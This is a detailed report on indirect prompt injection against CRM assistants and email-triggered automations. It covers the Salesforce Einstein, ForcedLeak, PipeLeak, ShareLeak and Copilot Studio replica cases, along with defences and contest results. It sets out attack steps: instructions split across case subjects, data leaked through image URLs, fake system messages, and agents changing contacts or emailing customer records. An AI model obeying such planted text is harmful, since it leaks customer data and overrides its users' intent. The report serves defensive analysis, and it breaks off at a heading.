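Dataconomy (2025) compares planting a prompt in a customer record to cross-site scripting, an older attack on websites. In the stored version of that attack, someone types code into a field such as a comment box, and the website saves it. When another person views the page, their browser runs the code with their access. An attacker targeting a CRM likewise needs no account, because the copilot reads the planted text while working for an employee who has one.

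As with SQL injection, programmers have a dependable fix for cross-site scripting that does not work on instructions in ordinary English.

Storing an email in a CRM can also remove the signs that it came from outside. In a mailbox, the email has a sender, headers and perhaps a warning that it came from another organisation. In a CRM, the same text may sit in a "Description" field beside colleagues' notes. If the software passes only that field to the model, little in the input shows that an outsider wrote the text.

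The text can then stay stored for months. Blocking the sender or adding a filter for incoming messages doesn't remove the saved copy. After one of the attacks described below, Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed* relayed advice to check existing leads.

The planted text may also take effect with wider permissions than it would have had when it arrived. A receptionist might see only incoming enquiries, while the sales manager who later asks about one of them can see every account. Adversa AI's *Salesforce Agentforce Agent Security Risks*, a profile by another security vendor, describes a setup in which an agent uses its creator's full permissions, whoever is asking. If an administrator built the agent, a junior employee's question about a lead could trigger a planted instruction that runs with the administrator's access.

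### Zenity's attack on Salesforce Einstein

Einstein, the assistant in Salesforce's CRM, had an unusual defence against planted text. When it looked up records, ordinary code displayed the results to the employee without the model reading them first. An instruction in a record therefore had no immediate effect. But the results stayed in the conversation, and the model could read them when the employee asked a follow-up question.

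Zenity's researchers used this gap to plant what they call prompt mines, instructions that take effect when the user asks a particular question. They first put a false name for the user in the subject line of a support case, and Einstein repeated the name when asked. They then planted a false list of accounts, with an instruction not to look up the real ones. When the user asked which accounts were available, Einstein gave the false list. It had displayed only the first three cases from the earlier lookup, so the user never saw the one containing the instruction.

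The lookup returned only one free-text field, the subject line, which Salesforce limits to 255 characters. For a more ambitious attack, the researchers created four cases and split their instructions across the subject lines, which together described a supposed company policy. When someone asked what the first case was about, Einstein was to fetch all the contacts and replace their details with an address the researchers had chosen.

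An employee then asked Einstein for the open cases, and then what the first one was about. Einstein changed the contacts without asking for approval. Zenity calls this a "0-click" attack, although, as with EchoLeak, the employee had to use the assistant. The attack worked only if the company had given Einstein a function for updating contacts, which Salesforce offered ready-made but did not include by default. Zenity gives no success rate.

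eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Vulnerable to ‘Silent Hijacking,’ Security Researchers Warn* describes the result as rerouting all customer communications to the attacker. Changed contact details could also weaken identity checks. Salesforce's *Secure Your Agentforce Custom Actions* recommends verifying customers with a one-time password sent to their email address. If an agent took that address from a record the attacker had altered, the attacker would receive the password. This is an inference from the two documents, and Zenity does not report testing it.

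Zenity Labs (2025) announced the attack at the Black Hat security conference on 6 August. Salesforce had told the researchers that its engineers already knew about the problem, but had given no date for a fix. On 14 August, according to Salesforce's *Security Advisories*, the company turned on a confirmation step for the contact-updating function used in the demonstration and for a related one. The notice cites prompt injection as the reason and does not mention Zenity.

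On 25 August Salesforce did the same for eight more functions, including those for cancelling orders and resetting passwords. It also recommended that customers require confirmation for sensitive functions they had built themselves.

A confirmation step works well against the contacts attack, because someone who has asked what a case is about will probably notice a request to edit a contact. The step does not prevent the false list of accounts, because Einstein produced that list without calling any function.

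### ForcedLeak

Noma Security found a way to take data out of Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for building AI agents, and reported it on 28 July 2025. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the flaw, named ForcedLeak, affected any organisation that used Agentforce with Web-to-Lead turned on. Noma had recently raised $100 million for its own agent security product, according to *Salesforce AI Hack Enabled CRM Data Theft* (Dissent, 2025).

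The attack began with a submission to a lead form. ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection* (2025) puts the limit of the form's description field at about 42,000 characters, so an attacker did not have to split the instructions as Zenity had. Noma's instructions were only a few lines long. Salesforce saved them with the rest of the submission, and they had no effect until an employee asked the agent about the lead.

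The planted text that Willison (2025) describes in *ForcedLeak* was a short list of questions. The agent was to count the company's leads, answer a question about mixing colours, and list the leads' email addresses. The colour question presumably tested whether the agent would answer something unrelated to sales, since the answer had no value to a thief. Listing the email addresses took the agent beyond the record the employee had asked about, to data that the person who filled in the form could not have seen.

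The last item on the list was an instruction to end the answer with an image and put the email addresses in the image's URL. Salesforce's content security policy still permitted a domain whose registration had expired, and Noma bought it for about $5. When the employee's browser requested the image, the email addresses appeared in the researchers' server logs.

Salesforce took back control of the domain. From 8 September it also enforced an allowlist, called Trusted URLs, for web addresses in agents' output. TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI* explains that administrators had to add every outside domain their agents needed or risk disruption.

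That makes each company partly responsible for the quality of its own list. PromptArmor advises administrators to avoid entries broad enough to cover sites where anyone can post content, and to block images from a listed domain unless an agent has to display them. Overly broad entries and unnecessary image permissions also made the image policies at Superhuman and ChatGPT ineffective.

A Salesforce spokesperson told Salesforce Ben, a trade publication, that the patches prevented agents from sending output to untrusted URLs. An agent that can send email can also leak data in its messages, without using a URL.

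### PipeLeak

On 15 April 2026 another firm, Capsule Security, disclosed PipeLeak, an attack on Agentforce. As in ForcedLeak, the attacker put instructions in a public lead form that required no login. When an employee asked the agent to review the lead, the agent followed the planted text, called a function that retrieved lead records, and emailed the results to an outside address, according to CSO Online's *Copilot and Agentforce fall to form-based prompt injection tricks* (2026). The attack could take many records in one run.

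VentureBeat's *Microsoft patched a Copilot Studio prompt injection. The data exfiltrated anyway* (2026) reports that Capsule found no limit on how much data the agent would send. The employee received no sign that data had left the company. Neither article gives the size of the test database, so the researchers may have run out of records before reaching a limit.

Restricting the agent to emailing the lead under review would not have stopped this attack, because the attacker had supplied that address. Limiting the lookup function to that lead's record would have helped more, because the agent would have had little to send the attacker except the attacker's own submission. It would also have made the agent less useful for comparing customers or spotting duplicates, which is a reason companies give agents broader access.

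### The dispute over responsibility

According to CSO Online, Salesforce acknowledged the prompt injection but called the way the data got out "configuration-specific" and pointed to its optional human approval. By this account, the company using Agentforce had chosen to let an agent send email unsupervised. That position has some support, since Salesforce's August 2025 notice had recommended confirmation for sensitive custom functions, and Adversa AI says the PipeLeak weakness is in custom-built agents.

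Capsule replied that the defaults were insecure and that text from a public form should not be able to change an agent's goal. Its chief executive, Naor Paz, rejected the proposed remedy, telling VentureBeat, "If the human should approve every single operation, it's not really an agent."

Paz's objection is strongest for an agent that answers strangers all day. Almost every email it sends is a response to untrusted text, so reviewing them all would leave little of the work automated. The objection is weaker for the case Capsule demonstrated, where an employee was present and had asked only for a lead to be reviewed. An approval request for an outgoing email would have interrupted that employee once, when the data was about to leave. CISO Whisperer's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* (2026) similarly recommends limiting or reviewing outgoing email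 when an agent is acting on untrusted input.

Both companies had a commercial interest in the answer. Capsule launched publicly on the day of the disclosure. Security Boulevard's *Capsule Security Emerges From Stealth to Secure AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) describes Capsule's software for checking an agent's tool calls automatically, which is more appealing if human approval seems impractical. Salesforce sells Agentforce as a way to automate work, and a fault in a customer's configuration reflects less badly on the platform than a fault in its design.

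After VentureBeat's article came out, a Salesforce spokesperson said the company had "remediated the specific scenario described" and that human confirmation was now on by default for email-based actions, according to Claw Times, which cites VentureBeat. Some reports had given the impression that Salesforce had fixed the problem earlier. An AI-generated summary in OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026), for example, refers to patches from both Salesforce and Microsoft, which had a similar flaw called ShareLeak. But VentureBeat had initially reported, based on Capsule's research, that Salesforce had closed the route used by ForcedLeak and left the email route open.

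In the August 2026 version of its profile, Adversa AI agrees that Salesforce's ready-made email functions now require confirmation by default, but says custom ones can still send without it unless the builder turns it on for each function. A company that built its own email function before April 2026 therefore shouldn't assume that the change protects it. Adversa also says the custom route can still be exploited after a patch, but its evidence is Capsule's original research, which predates the new default.

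How much approval protects also depends on who gives it. An employee talking to the agent can refuse an unexpected email. When a customer is talking to the agent, their approval might prevent someone else's planted text from cancelling an order, but it doesn't protect the company if the customer is the attacker. An agent that starts when an email arrives may have nobody to ask.

### What carries over to email

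Noma and Capsule used web forms, and Zenity says its contacts attack also starts from one. Zenity says Email-to-Case is equally open, and Adversa AI lists incoming customer emails among the text that reaches Agentforce agents without dedicated injection detection, but the exploit Adversa cites as proof is ForcedLeak. These attacks would probably work by email too, since the model reads a saved record either way, but the demonstrations did not show this.

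These attacks might work differently by email than through a form, partly because email is more likely to pass through a spam filter. Zenity's attack looks the easiest to adapt. Email-to-Case normally uses an email's subject as the case's subject, so four emails could deliver the attack's four short texts. The other two attacks depend on the agent reading a longer field. An email synced to a customer's record may be stored separately from the description that Noma used, and an agent might not retrieve the email when someone asks about the lead.

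Zenity demonstrated an email attack on Salesforce data through an agent built with Microsoft's Copilot Studio. The consulting firm McKinsey had built a customer-service agent that Microsoft presented as an example for other businesses. According to Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer*, any incoming email could start that agent. A Cloud Security Alliance article explains that the researchers built a simplified replica of the agent and connected it to Salesforce. Mitchell (2025), in *A Customer Service AI Agent Spits Out Complete Salesforce Records*, reports that they used a Salesforce sandbox, a test environment.

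The researchers claimed in their email that part of the agent's own instructions had ended up in the message by mistake. As a supposed correction, they told the agent to include the company's account records in its reply. The agent sent them the records.

| | Einstein | ForcedLeak | PipeLeak | Replica of McKinsey's agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How the text arrived | Web form | Web form | Web form | Email |
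| What set it off | Two questions about support cases | A question about the lead | A request to review the lead | The email's arrival |
| What the agent did | Changed contact details | Put leads' addresses in an image request | Emailed lead records to an outsider | Emailed account records to an outsider |
| What the vendor did | Required confirmation for contact updates | Enforced a URL allowlist and recovered the domain | Required confirmation for email actions by default | Blocked the injection, according to Microsoft |

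The replica read the message, looked up the data and replied in one run, without needing a stored record or an employee's question. *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2025), an independent account, calls the security researchers' report of this attack sobering, even though its author is suspicious of such reports because so many are overhyped. Mitchell reports that Microsoft says the injection no longer works. But a company that connects such an agent to its whole customer database still relies on Microsoft to recognise future injections that are worded differently.

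ServiceNow, which sells software for handling support requests, limits what an emailed request can access. According to ServiceNow's *Use email agentic workflow*, an action started by an email runs with the sender's permissions, and guests receive a role that is restricted by default. If a stranger emailed an agent asking for every customer's details, it would search with a guest's permissions and should find nothing.

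This addresses the confused deputy problem directly, but it depends on identifying the sender correctly and on administrators not giving the guest role too many permissions. It also covers only the action the email triggers. If the system saves the message in a ticket and an employee later asks an assistant to summarise it, the planted text could take effect with the employee's permissions, because the employee made the request.

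## No-code automations triggered by email

The replica of McKinsey's customer-service agent started working when an email arrived, without an employee prompting it. People who don't program can use services such as Zapier, Make, n8n, Power Automate and Copilot Studio to build automations that start the same way.

A simple email automation has a trigger, a model step and an action. The trigger is the event that starts the workflow, such as a new message in a particular mailbox. The model step puts selected parts of the message into a prompt and sends it to a language model. The action uses the model's reply, for example to add a row to a spreadsheet or send an email. Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group, says people mainly use Zapier and n8n to connect applications such as Gmail, Slack and Google Sheets with AI models.

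In the attacks on mail clients and CRM copilots, the attacker usually had to wait for someone to use the assistant. With an email trigger, the attacker can start the model at any time, and repeatedly, by sending an email. Microsoft's *Data policy example* explains how administrators can block these triggers in Copilot Studio, and lists preventing data exfiltration as one reason to do so.

Strange results may also go unnoticed. Someone who asks a mail client for a summary reads the answer, but an automation may write its output to a spreadsheet that people check once a month. Logs can have gaps too. When Datadog Security Labs, part of a company that sells monitoring software, changed a Copilot Studio agent's authentication settings in a test, the log entry that Microsoft's documentation describes did not appear. Conversations with people who had not signed in would also be missing from the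 usual log.

### Whose connections the workflow uses

Automations can run with their builder's access, as in Copilot Studio. A tool's connection uses the builder's own credentials by default, according to TechNadu's *How Microsoft Copilot Studio Creator Permissions Expand the Blast Radius*, and the available connections cover mail, files, the staff directory, CRM software and source code. In *Inside Copilot Studio*, BeyondTrust, which sells software for controlling privileged access, calls using the builder's credentials an "anti-pattern", a common design that tends to cause trouble.

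A builder can create a serious weakness through choices that each seem reasonable. Microsoft (2026) describes a support employee who builds a help desk agent and connects it to a company database to improve its answers. The employee then decides that the agent doesn't need to check users' identities because only colleagues will use it. Microsoft says such agents are surprisingly common and that security teams rarely get a warning when someone creates one. Its list of ten common misconfigurations also includes agents whose owner is no longer active. These agents can keep running with outdated logic and access that nobody manages.

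Microsoft has added alternatives to the builder's credentials. Builders can configure tools to use the credentials of whoever is using the agent. Microsoft's *MC1066888* announced that, from June 2025, people sharing an agent could each supply their own credentials for its trigger. In July 2026, Microsoft was still developing a setting that would let administrators forbid the use of the builder's credentials, according to *RM566997* (2026).

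These options work best when several colleagues share an agent that processes each person's own mail, because an email to one of them then triggers the agent with only that person's access. They help less with a public address for invoices or complaints. Outside senders have no company account, so the workflow has to run under another account, and the damage depends on what that account can access. ServiceNow addresses this with a restricted guest role, but a workflow that runs on its builder's connections has no equivalent.

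### Model steps and agent steps

How far an injected instruction can go depends mostly on whether the model chooses what happens next.

In a model step, the model returns text, and the software passes it to a next step that the builder fixed in advance. In an agent step, the builder gives the model a goal and a set of tools, and the model chooses which tools to call, in what order and with what inputs. An injection can change the text that moves through the workflow in either kind of step, but in an agent step it can also change which actions run and in what order.

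Copilot Studio offers both "deterministic" agent flows and agents that start on an event and act by themselves, according to Microsoft's *Get informed*. "Deterministic" describes the sequence of steps, and a model inside such a flow can still write something false. When an event triggers a self-acting agent, the software can build and run a new plan that combines prepared conversations, tools and sources of company information (Microsoft, 2026). Microsoft's security researchers compare influencing that plan to running code inside a sandbox made up of everything the agent can do.

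A model step can be riskier than it looks if its output selects the workflow's next step or fills in a sensitive part of a fixed action. When the model's label determines which path the workflow takes, an attacker can use an injected instruction to change the path, though only to one the builder created. When a "send email" step takes its recipient from the model's output, an attacker can supply the address, even though the model doesn't decide whether to send the email.

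### An invoice sorter built two ways

Suppose the furniture company wants to sort the invoices that suppliers email to a published address.

In the first build, a model step extracts the supplier's name, the amount and the due date, and labels the invoice "routine", "query" or "urgent". A fixed step adds these four values to a new row of a payments spreadsheet. Another fixed step sends the supplier a standard acknowledgement, with no text from the model. The company has told the model to label any invoice from a new supplier "query", and invoices with that label go to a manager. Staff pay routine invoices under £500 without further approval.

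A stranger emails a false invoice for £4,800 and adds, in white type, an instruction to record the amount as £480 and the label as "routine". If the model follows the instruction, the invoice skips the manager. If a clerk then pays the amount on the attached document instead of the amount in the spreadsheet, the stranger receives £4,800.

The wrong label does more harm than it first appears to, because the label is meant to be the company's own judgement and the injection let the stranger make it. The stranger wrote the invoice and could already claim any amount. A wrong amount helps the attacker when it differs from the one a person later acts on, as it did here.

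The company's second build copies an example from Microsoft's article, in which a finance agent at a fictional firm processes every message sent to an invoice address. The agent can create and update CRM records, send confirmations to senders, and search a file of finance policies. Its instructions limit it to invoices and basic finance questions. Microsoft warns that an email's content can lead the agent to depart from these instructions, because the model can combine its tools and information freely.

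In Microsoft's attack scenario, an apparent invoice contains a hidden instruction for the agent to search its sources for unrelated sensitive information and send it to the attacker. Microsoft uses the scenario to promote its security product Defender, which blocks the search. The company says the scenario is inspired by observed and emerging techniques, but doesn't name a victim.

At the furniture company, the same kind of message could make the agent look up a rival supplier's price and include it in the confirmation to the sender. It could also make the agent change another supplier's bank details. The table assumes that the agent's email tool accepts any address and that its CRM connection can read and edit every supplier's record.

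| What the injected message might do | Model step with fixed next steps | Agent step |
|---|---|---|
| Record a wrong label or amount | Yes | Yes |
| Alter another supplier's record | No | Yes |
| Look up other suppliers' prices | No | Yes |
| Email private data to the sender | No, because the acknowledgement is standard text | Yes |
| Email a third party | No, because the workflow sets the recipient | Yes |

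The agent is also harder to test. The first build runs the same steps in the same order for every message, while an agent with three tools that can make up to five calls per message has 363 possible sequences of calls, not counting differences in what each call contains.

Two small changes to the first build could expose the company's private data. Suppose the builder adds the full supplier list, with bank details, to the prompt so that the model can match names more accurately, then lets the model write a friendlier acknowledgement. A stranger's emailed instruction could now make the model copy the list into the acknowledgement, which the fixed email step would send. The model still can't choose actions, but it has private data in its context and a way to get text to an outsider.

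An agent's individual functions can also do more than their builder expects. Tenable, which sells software for finding such weaknesses, describes a test in *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (2025). Its researchers built a travel-booking agent without code and filled it with invented customers and card numbers. The agent could create, retrieve and update bookings in SharePoint, Microsoft's system for shared files and lists. It refused to answer when asked plainly about its functions, but listed them all when the researchers presented the question as part of its instructions.

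The builders had chosen a function that retrieves one booking at a time, intending to stop customers from seeing each other's details. Without using prompt injection, the researchers asked for bookings 23 to 25, and the agent called the function three times and returned the card details for each. They then used an injected instruction to make the agent change the cost of a trip from $1,000 to $0. The update function was meant to let customers change details such as their travel dates, but it could also edit the price.

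Tenable's researchers typed their requests into a chat window. This was direct injection, so the test doesn't show that an email would have worked. The lesson about functions still applies to the invoice sorter, where a function for correcting due dates could also edit bank details unless the builder or the connected system restricts which fields it can change.

### How the McKinsey replica gave up its data

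Zenity Labs' researchers built a replica of McKinsey's agent and extracted data from it in stages. The original, which Microsoft showed in a video in October 2024, read customers' requests, looked up their earlier projects, and forwarded each request to a suitable consultant. The replica had a file matching customer accounts to support staff, and functions for looking up Salesforce records and sending email.

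Zenity Labs first emailed an instruction to send the names of the agent's information sources to an outside address. The agent replied with the name of the file. In a second, very similar email, Zenity Labs asked what tools the agent had. The agent listed its functions for sending email and retrieving records, along with an internal function that Copilot Studio uses to search an agent's sources.

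In the next email, the researchers named the file and asked for its contents, and the agent sent all of it, about ten rows. Zenity says the agent could leak about 100 rows at a time. The researchers then told the agent how to use the Salesforce function, and it emailed them dozens of full customer records, as many as fitted in one message.

This agent answered its attackers, so each reply helped them write the next message. Zenity does not report whether the final email would have worked without the earlier ones.

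A fixed workflow could have done the replica's basic job by looking up the customer's account in the file and sending the request to the employee listed there, using a model only to write a summary. An injected instruction could still corrupt the summary, but it would go to that employee rather than the attacker. The original agent's job is harder to reduce to fixed steps, because choosing the best consultant based on past projects requires judgement.

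Zenity reported the problem on 21 February 2025. Microsoft confirmed it on 13 March, issued a fix on 24 April, rated it critical and paid an $8,000 reward. Zenity concluded from its own tests that the fix mainly filtered out known injections and that different wording could still succeed. Zenity benefits from that conclusion because it sells protection for Copilot Studio agents, but Microsoft's confirmation and payment support the original finding. PromptRiskDB's *Data Exfiltration via Agent Tools in Copilot Studio*, an entry in a catalogue of AI security cases, classes the work as an exercise.

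### ShareLeak

Capsule Security, which also found PipeLeak in Salesforce's agents, found a flaw in Copilot Studio that it named ShareLeak. The attacker used a SharePoint form rather than an email, filling in a public comment field with text that imitated a system message. Copilot Studio joined this text directly to the agent's instructions, according to CSO Online. The agent then collected customers' names, addresses and phone numbers from connected SharePoint lists and sent them to an outside email address through Outlook.

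Data loss prevention software did not block the email because the system treated sending mail through Outlook as an authorised action. The attacker got the agent to use its own permission to send the message, as in the confused deputy problem.

Capsule found the flaw on 24 November 2025. Microsoft confirmed it on 5 December and deployed a patch on 15 January 2026. A week later, Microsoft published it as CVE-2026-21520 in the CVE list, a public register of software vulnerabilities. The entry, MITRE's *Copilot Studio Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), gives the flaw a severity score of 7.5 out of 10 and indicates that an attacker needs neither an account nor any action by a user. Microsoft rated the flaw "Critical" on its own severity scale, as STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-21520 — Copilot Studio Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) shows.

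VentureBeat and CSO Online both report that data got out during Capsule's testing even though Microsoft's safety mechanisms flagged the request as suspicious. Neither article reports a test after 15 January. The title of VentureBeat's article, *Microsoft patched a Copilot Studio prompt injection. The data exfiltrated anyway*, seems to claim that data still left after the patch, but the article doesn't support that reading.

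Capsule described the flaw as patched, according to SecurityBrief Asia. STAR Labs' copy of Microsoft's data lists an official fix and no exploitation. An assessment that the US cybersecurity agency CISA added to the CVE record on 24 January also lists no exploitation. Customers did not have to install anything because Microsoft runs Copilot Studio on its own servers.

The record has no details of what Microsoft changed, so outsiders can't tell whether the patch separates form text from instructions or only detects Capsule's wording. Capsule's test shows that detecting an injection is not enough if the software still lets the action proceed.

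VentureBeat advises companies to examine their agents' activity between 24 November and 15 January. Capsule found the flaw on 24 November, but it may have existed before then, so a company with older logs has reason to start earlier.

ShareLeak is probably relevant to email too, because an email trigger can put a stranger's text in the same context as a form submission. Capsule did not demonstrate the attack by email, but Zenity's replica had already sent out customer data after receiving an email.

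### Phishing sent through n8n

Criminals use automation services against real people, but the best-documented campaigns do not involve prompt injection. Cisco Talos found that attackers used n8n to deliver malware and track recipients through emails sent between October 2025 and March 2026.

The attackers relied on webhooks, which are web addresses that start a workflow when something requests them. In one campaign, an email that appeared to share a Microsoft OneDrive folder linked to an n8n webhook. Clicking the link opened a page with a CAPTCHA and then a download button. The file came from another server, but the browser treated it as coming from n8n's domain, which people and security filters are more likely to trust. Opening the file installed an altered version of a legitimate remote administration program, which gave the attackers continuing access to the computer.

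Other emails contained an invisible image with a webhook address. When the recipient's mail program loaded the image, the sender learned from the request who had opened the message and something about their device.

In these campaigns the attackers built the workflows themselves and targeted people rather than models, so better resistance to injected instructions would have made no difference. A company could be a victim without owning any automations. Talos, whose parent company sells email security, counted about 686% more emails with n8n webhook links in March 2026 than in January 2025. It attributes the increase only partly to abuse and does not give the underlying numbers, so the figure is a poor measure of the number of attacks, and it does not measure how often attackers inject instructions into other people's n8n workflows.

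### Relaying between tools

Relaying means passing an injected instruction through one tool to another with wider access, as could happen with the two tools that shared a customer record. Even a model step that fills in a single field can relay an instruction.

Suppose the furniture company's automation summarises each new enquiry and saves the summary in the "Notes" field of the customer's CRM record. It can't see other customers' records or send anything. In an emailed enquiry, a stranger tells the automation to end its summary with an instruction for the CRM copilot to include other customers' prices in any quotation for the stranger. Three weeks later, a salesperson asks the copilot to draft that quotation. The copilot reads the instruction in a note written by the company's own automation, and may include the prices in the draft.

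There is evidence for each half of this example. ERNW's researchers could add a word of their choice to Shortwave's summaries by politely asking for it in an email. Infosecurity Magazine reports that in ForcedLeak, the malicious instructions came from a web form and were stored in Salesforce's customer data. Neither case tested the whole route, in which one model rewrites the text and a second model then acts on it.

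The summary makes the attack harder, because the first model has to reproduce the attacker's sentence closely enough for the second to follow it. If the first does so one time in five, and the second then follows it one time in five, an email succeeds one time in 25. An attacker who sent 50 such emails would still have about an 87% chance of at least one success, assuming the attempts were independent and an employee later used the copilot on every record.

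An instruction is also harder to trace back to the email from a summary than from a saved copy, because a search for the original wording might find nothing. A developer who tells the copilot to distrust incoming email may not think to tell it to distrust notes from the company's own automation too.

Shared files can also carry instructions. In another of Microsoft's scenarios, an employee edits a SharePoint document to include instructions for an agent that summarises files. The agent opens a list of transactions that the employee has no permission to read, then tries to email it outside the company. This attack requires an insider because outsiders can't edit the document, but if an automation saved email attachments in the same place, an outsider could supply the document by email.

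A stranger's message can be relayed without an employee asking a question, because one workflow's action can trigger another. If the first automation updates a customer's record in response to the message, that change can start a second automation whose model can send email.

The two tools may also belong to different teams, so a marketing employee who builds the summariser may not know what the sales team's copilot can do. Even a review of both tools together can go out of date. If the company approves the summariser in January and gives the copilot an email function in March, the new function opens the route to the outside, even though nobody has edited the summariser.

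## Which safeguards reduce the risk, and by how much

The furniture company could disrupt the attack that passes from its summariser to its CRM copilot in two ways. It could make the models less likely to follow planted instructions by choosing a better-trained model, adding warnings to the system prompt, running a detector or removing hidden text. It could also limit what a model can do if it follows them, by cutting permissions, restricting recipients, blocking routes for sending data out, requiring a person to confirm actions, or preventing the model that processes email from calling functions that take actions.

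Researchers can count how often a model follows injected instructions, so safeguards meant to prevent this usually come with a percentage, while limits on what a tool can do usually don't. A tool with no function for sending email can't send any, however often its model follows injected instructions, but this limit doesn't prevent other actions.

### Making obedience less likely

Developers train models to give the user's instructions priority over text in an email, and train them on many example injections so that they learn to ignore such attacks. Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) warns that a model trained on attacks that beat earlier versions may still fail on unfamiliar ones, even in the same scenario. Google therefore trained on a wider range of scenarios and attacks. But Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt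 injection*, reports research in which training on more injections left agents easier to hijack, and warns that a large collection may repeat the same attack many times.

A warning in the system prompt is the cheapest safeguard for a small vendor. Spotlighting is a more elaborate version in which the software puts markers with a random ending around each email and tells the model not to follow instructions in text marked this way. It may also replace the spaces in the email with a short random string. An attacker can't easily imitate markers that change, but the safeguard still depends on the model following the warning.

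Detectors are meant to catch an injection before it does harm. A text classifier is a model trained to label messages as harmless or malicious. An LLM judge is a second language model that is asked whether a message contains an injection. An activation probe compares the numbers inside a model before and after it reads an email, and flags a change that suggests the model has taken on a different task.

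A developer can also remove hidden text, such as zero-size type and invisible characters, so the model's input is closer to what the recipient sees. This does not remove instructions written in visible text.

### LLMail-Inject

The most detailed comparison of these safeguards for email comes from a public contest run mainly by Microsoft researchers. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes 461,640 injection attempts by 839 participants between December 2024 and April 2025.

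Each participant wrote an email meant to make a simulated assistant send a message its user had not requested. The assistant ran on GPT-4o-mini or Phi-3, both small models. At two of the four levels, the user asked for a summary of the latest two or ten emails, which always included the participant's. At the other two, the user asked about a topic, so the participant's email first had to rank among the ten most relevant. At one of these levels, the participant also had to get the assistant to find a profit forecast in another email and send it out.

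Participants knew which safeguard they faced and roughly how it worked. They couldn't see the assistant's answer, but the organisers told them which steps of each attempt had succeeded. An outsider emailing an unfamiliar company would usually learn less.

In the table, the share of successful teams is for the profit-forecast level with GPT-4o-mini. The attempt counts are averages across levels in the first phase, for teams that eventually succeeded. The researchers measured the detection rates later by rerunning the detectors on attacks that had made the assistant call its email function.

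| Safeguard | Teams that succeeded | Failed attempts before first success | Attacks detected, first phase | Attacks detected, second phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier (newer version for detection rates) | 60% | 89 | 68% | 49% |
| Spotlighting | 53% | Not given | Does not detect | Does not detect |
| Activation probe | 44% | 159 | 76% to 95%, depending on the model | 90% to 99.8% |
| LLM judge | 32% | 506 | 99.4% | 96.5% |
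| All combined | 17% | Not given | 99.8% (detectors only) | Not given |

The number of attempts varied widely between teams, so it is only a rough guide to effort. The ranking is more dependable because it stayed similar when the researchers measured it in other ways. The LLM judge did well, but each check needs another model call, which adds cost and delay.

Fewer than 1% of the roughly 371,000 attempts in the first phase succeeded from start to finish. About half of all attempts escaped detection, but only 4% of those made the assistant call its email function, compared with about 19% of the attempts that a detector caught. Wording mild enough to pass a detector seems less likely to make the model follow the instruction, which helps explain why combining safeguards worked best.

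For the second phase, the organisers improved the safeguards and blocked paraphrases of earlier attacks. Nobody then beat the full combination on GPT-4o-mini. The organisers changed several things at once, so the result doesn't show which change mattered. They also left out the two levels that involved a search.

Detectors also raise false alarms. The organisers set the classifiers to flag fewer than 5% of harmless test messages. At 5%, someone who receives 100 emails a day would get five false alarms a day, and might soon stop reading the warnings.

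One successful attack email read like a note from a stressed colleague, mentioning an overdue confirmation, an angry boss and an offer of pizza and beer. It contained no hidden text for a filter to remove. Ordinary work emails also ask people to do things, so a classifier that looks only at wording has little evidence to distinguish them from attacks. Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest that detectors should instead consider whom an instruction addresses and whether the user asked for the proposed action.

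### Fixed tests and attackers who adapt

The contest's attacks also exposed weaknesses that standard tests had missed. When Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed them on models that had not been in the contest, they succeeded 58% of the time against GPT-4o, 47% against GPT-5 mini, about 23% against GPT-5 and 32% against Meta SecAlign, a model trained specifically to resist prompt injection. SecAlign's attack success rate had been below 5% on AgentDojo, a widely used set of simulated tasks in which agents handle email, banking, travel and workplace chat. GPT-5's had been 0.2% or less on every agent benchmark in the comparison.

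These benchmarks mostly use fixed templates, such as a command to ignore earlier instructions. A model can learn to resist those templates and still obey an injected email that reads like a persuasive request from a colleague.

An attacker who can keep trying is even harder to stop. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) used an automated search that kept adjusting the wording of its attacks. The search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both spotlighting and a method that repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Human participants found 265 successful attacks on spotlighting and 178 on the repeated request. Spotlighting may therefore stop a generic injection in a mass mailing, but it offers little protection from someone who practises on the same product.

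*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar test with more than 20,000 attacks on nine arrangements of safeguards. The attacker was an agent that revised its approach over hundreds of rounds based on the target's responses. Every arrangement that relied on the model to protect itself eventually leaked the planted secrets. The only one that prevented leaks, across 15,000 attacks, was a filter in ordinary code that checked each response before delivery. This result is less impressive for email because, although a program can look for a secret it has been given, nobody can list every confidential sentence in a mailbox.

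Some attacks contain no instruction for a detector to find. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes two tests of Auto Mode in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. An outside firm commissioned by Anthropic ran 72 scenarios ten times each and recorded no successful attack. Johann Rehberger then tried a targeted attack and succeeded roughly 60% to 80% of the time, on a small sample.

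Rehberger's web page presented a series of ordinary technical obstacles, and the model's attempts to get around them led it to load a file he had supplied. The page contained no instructions to do anything harmful. The 720 earlier runs did not include this attack because they covered only attacks the firm had thought of.

### When the warning comes after the action

A detector also has to act in time. In Salt Labs' 2026 test of Manus with Gmail, the agent caught the first hidden instruction, but the researchers concluded that it had begun to follow the email and stopped only when a security mechanism flagged the action as dangerous. They wondered what would happen if the mechanism missed it.

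According to TechRadar, the researchers tried several disguises and settled on a rarely used way of writing JavaScript with very few different characters. Manus apparently tried to decode the text to display it, and ran the code in the process. The code was harmless and produced the expected output. Manus then warned the user that the email was malicious.

A log would have recorded this as a detected attack, but the warning could only help the user clean up afterwards. The researchers reported the flaw through Meta's bug bounty programme, and Manus no longer has it. They tested one product and report no victims, but any tool that starts decoding attachments or running code before its detector has finished could fail the same way.

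### What developers' current figures say

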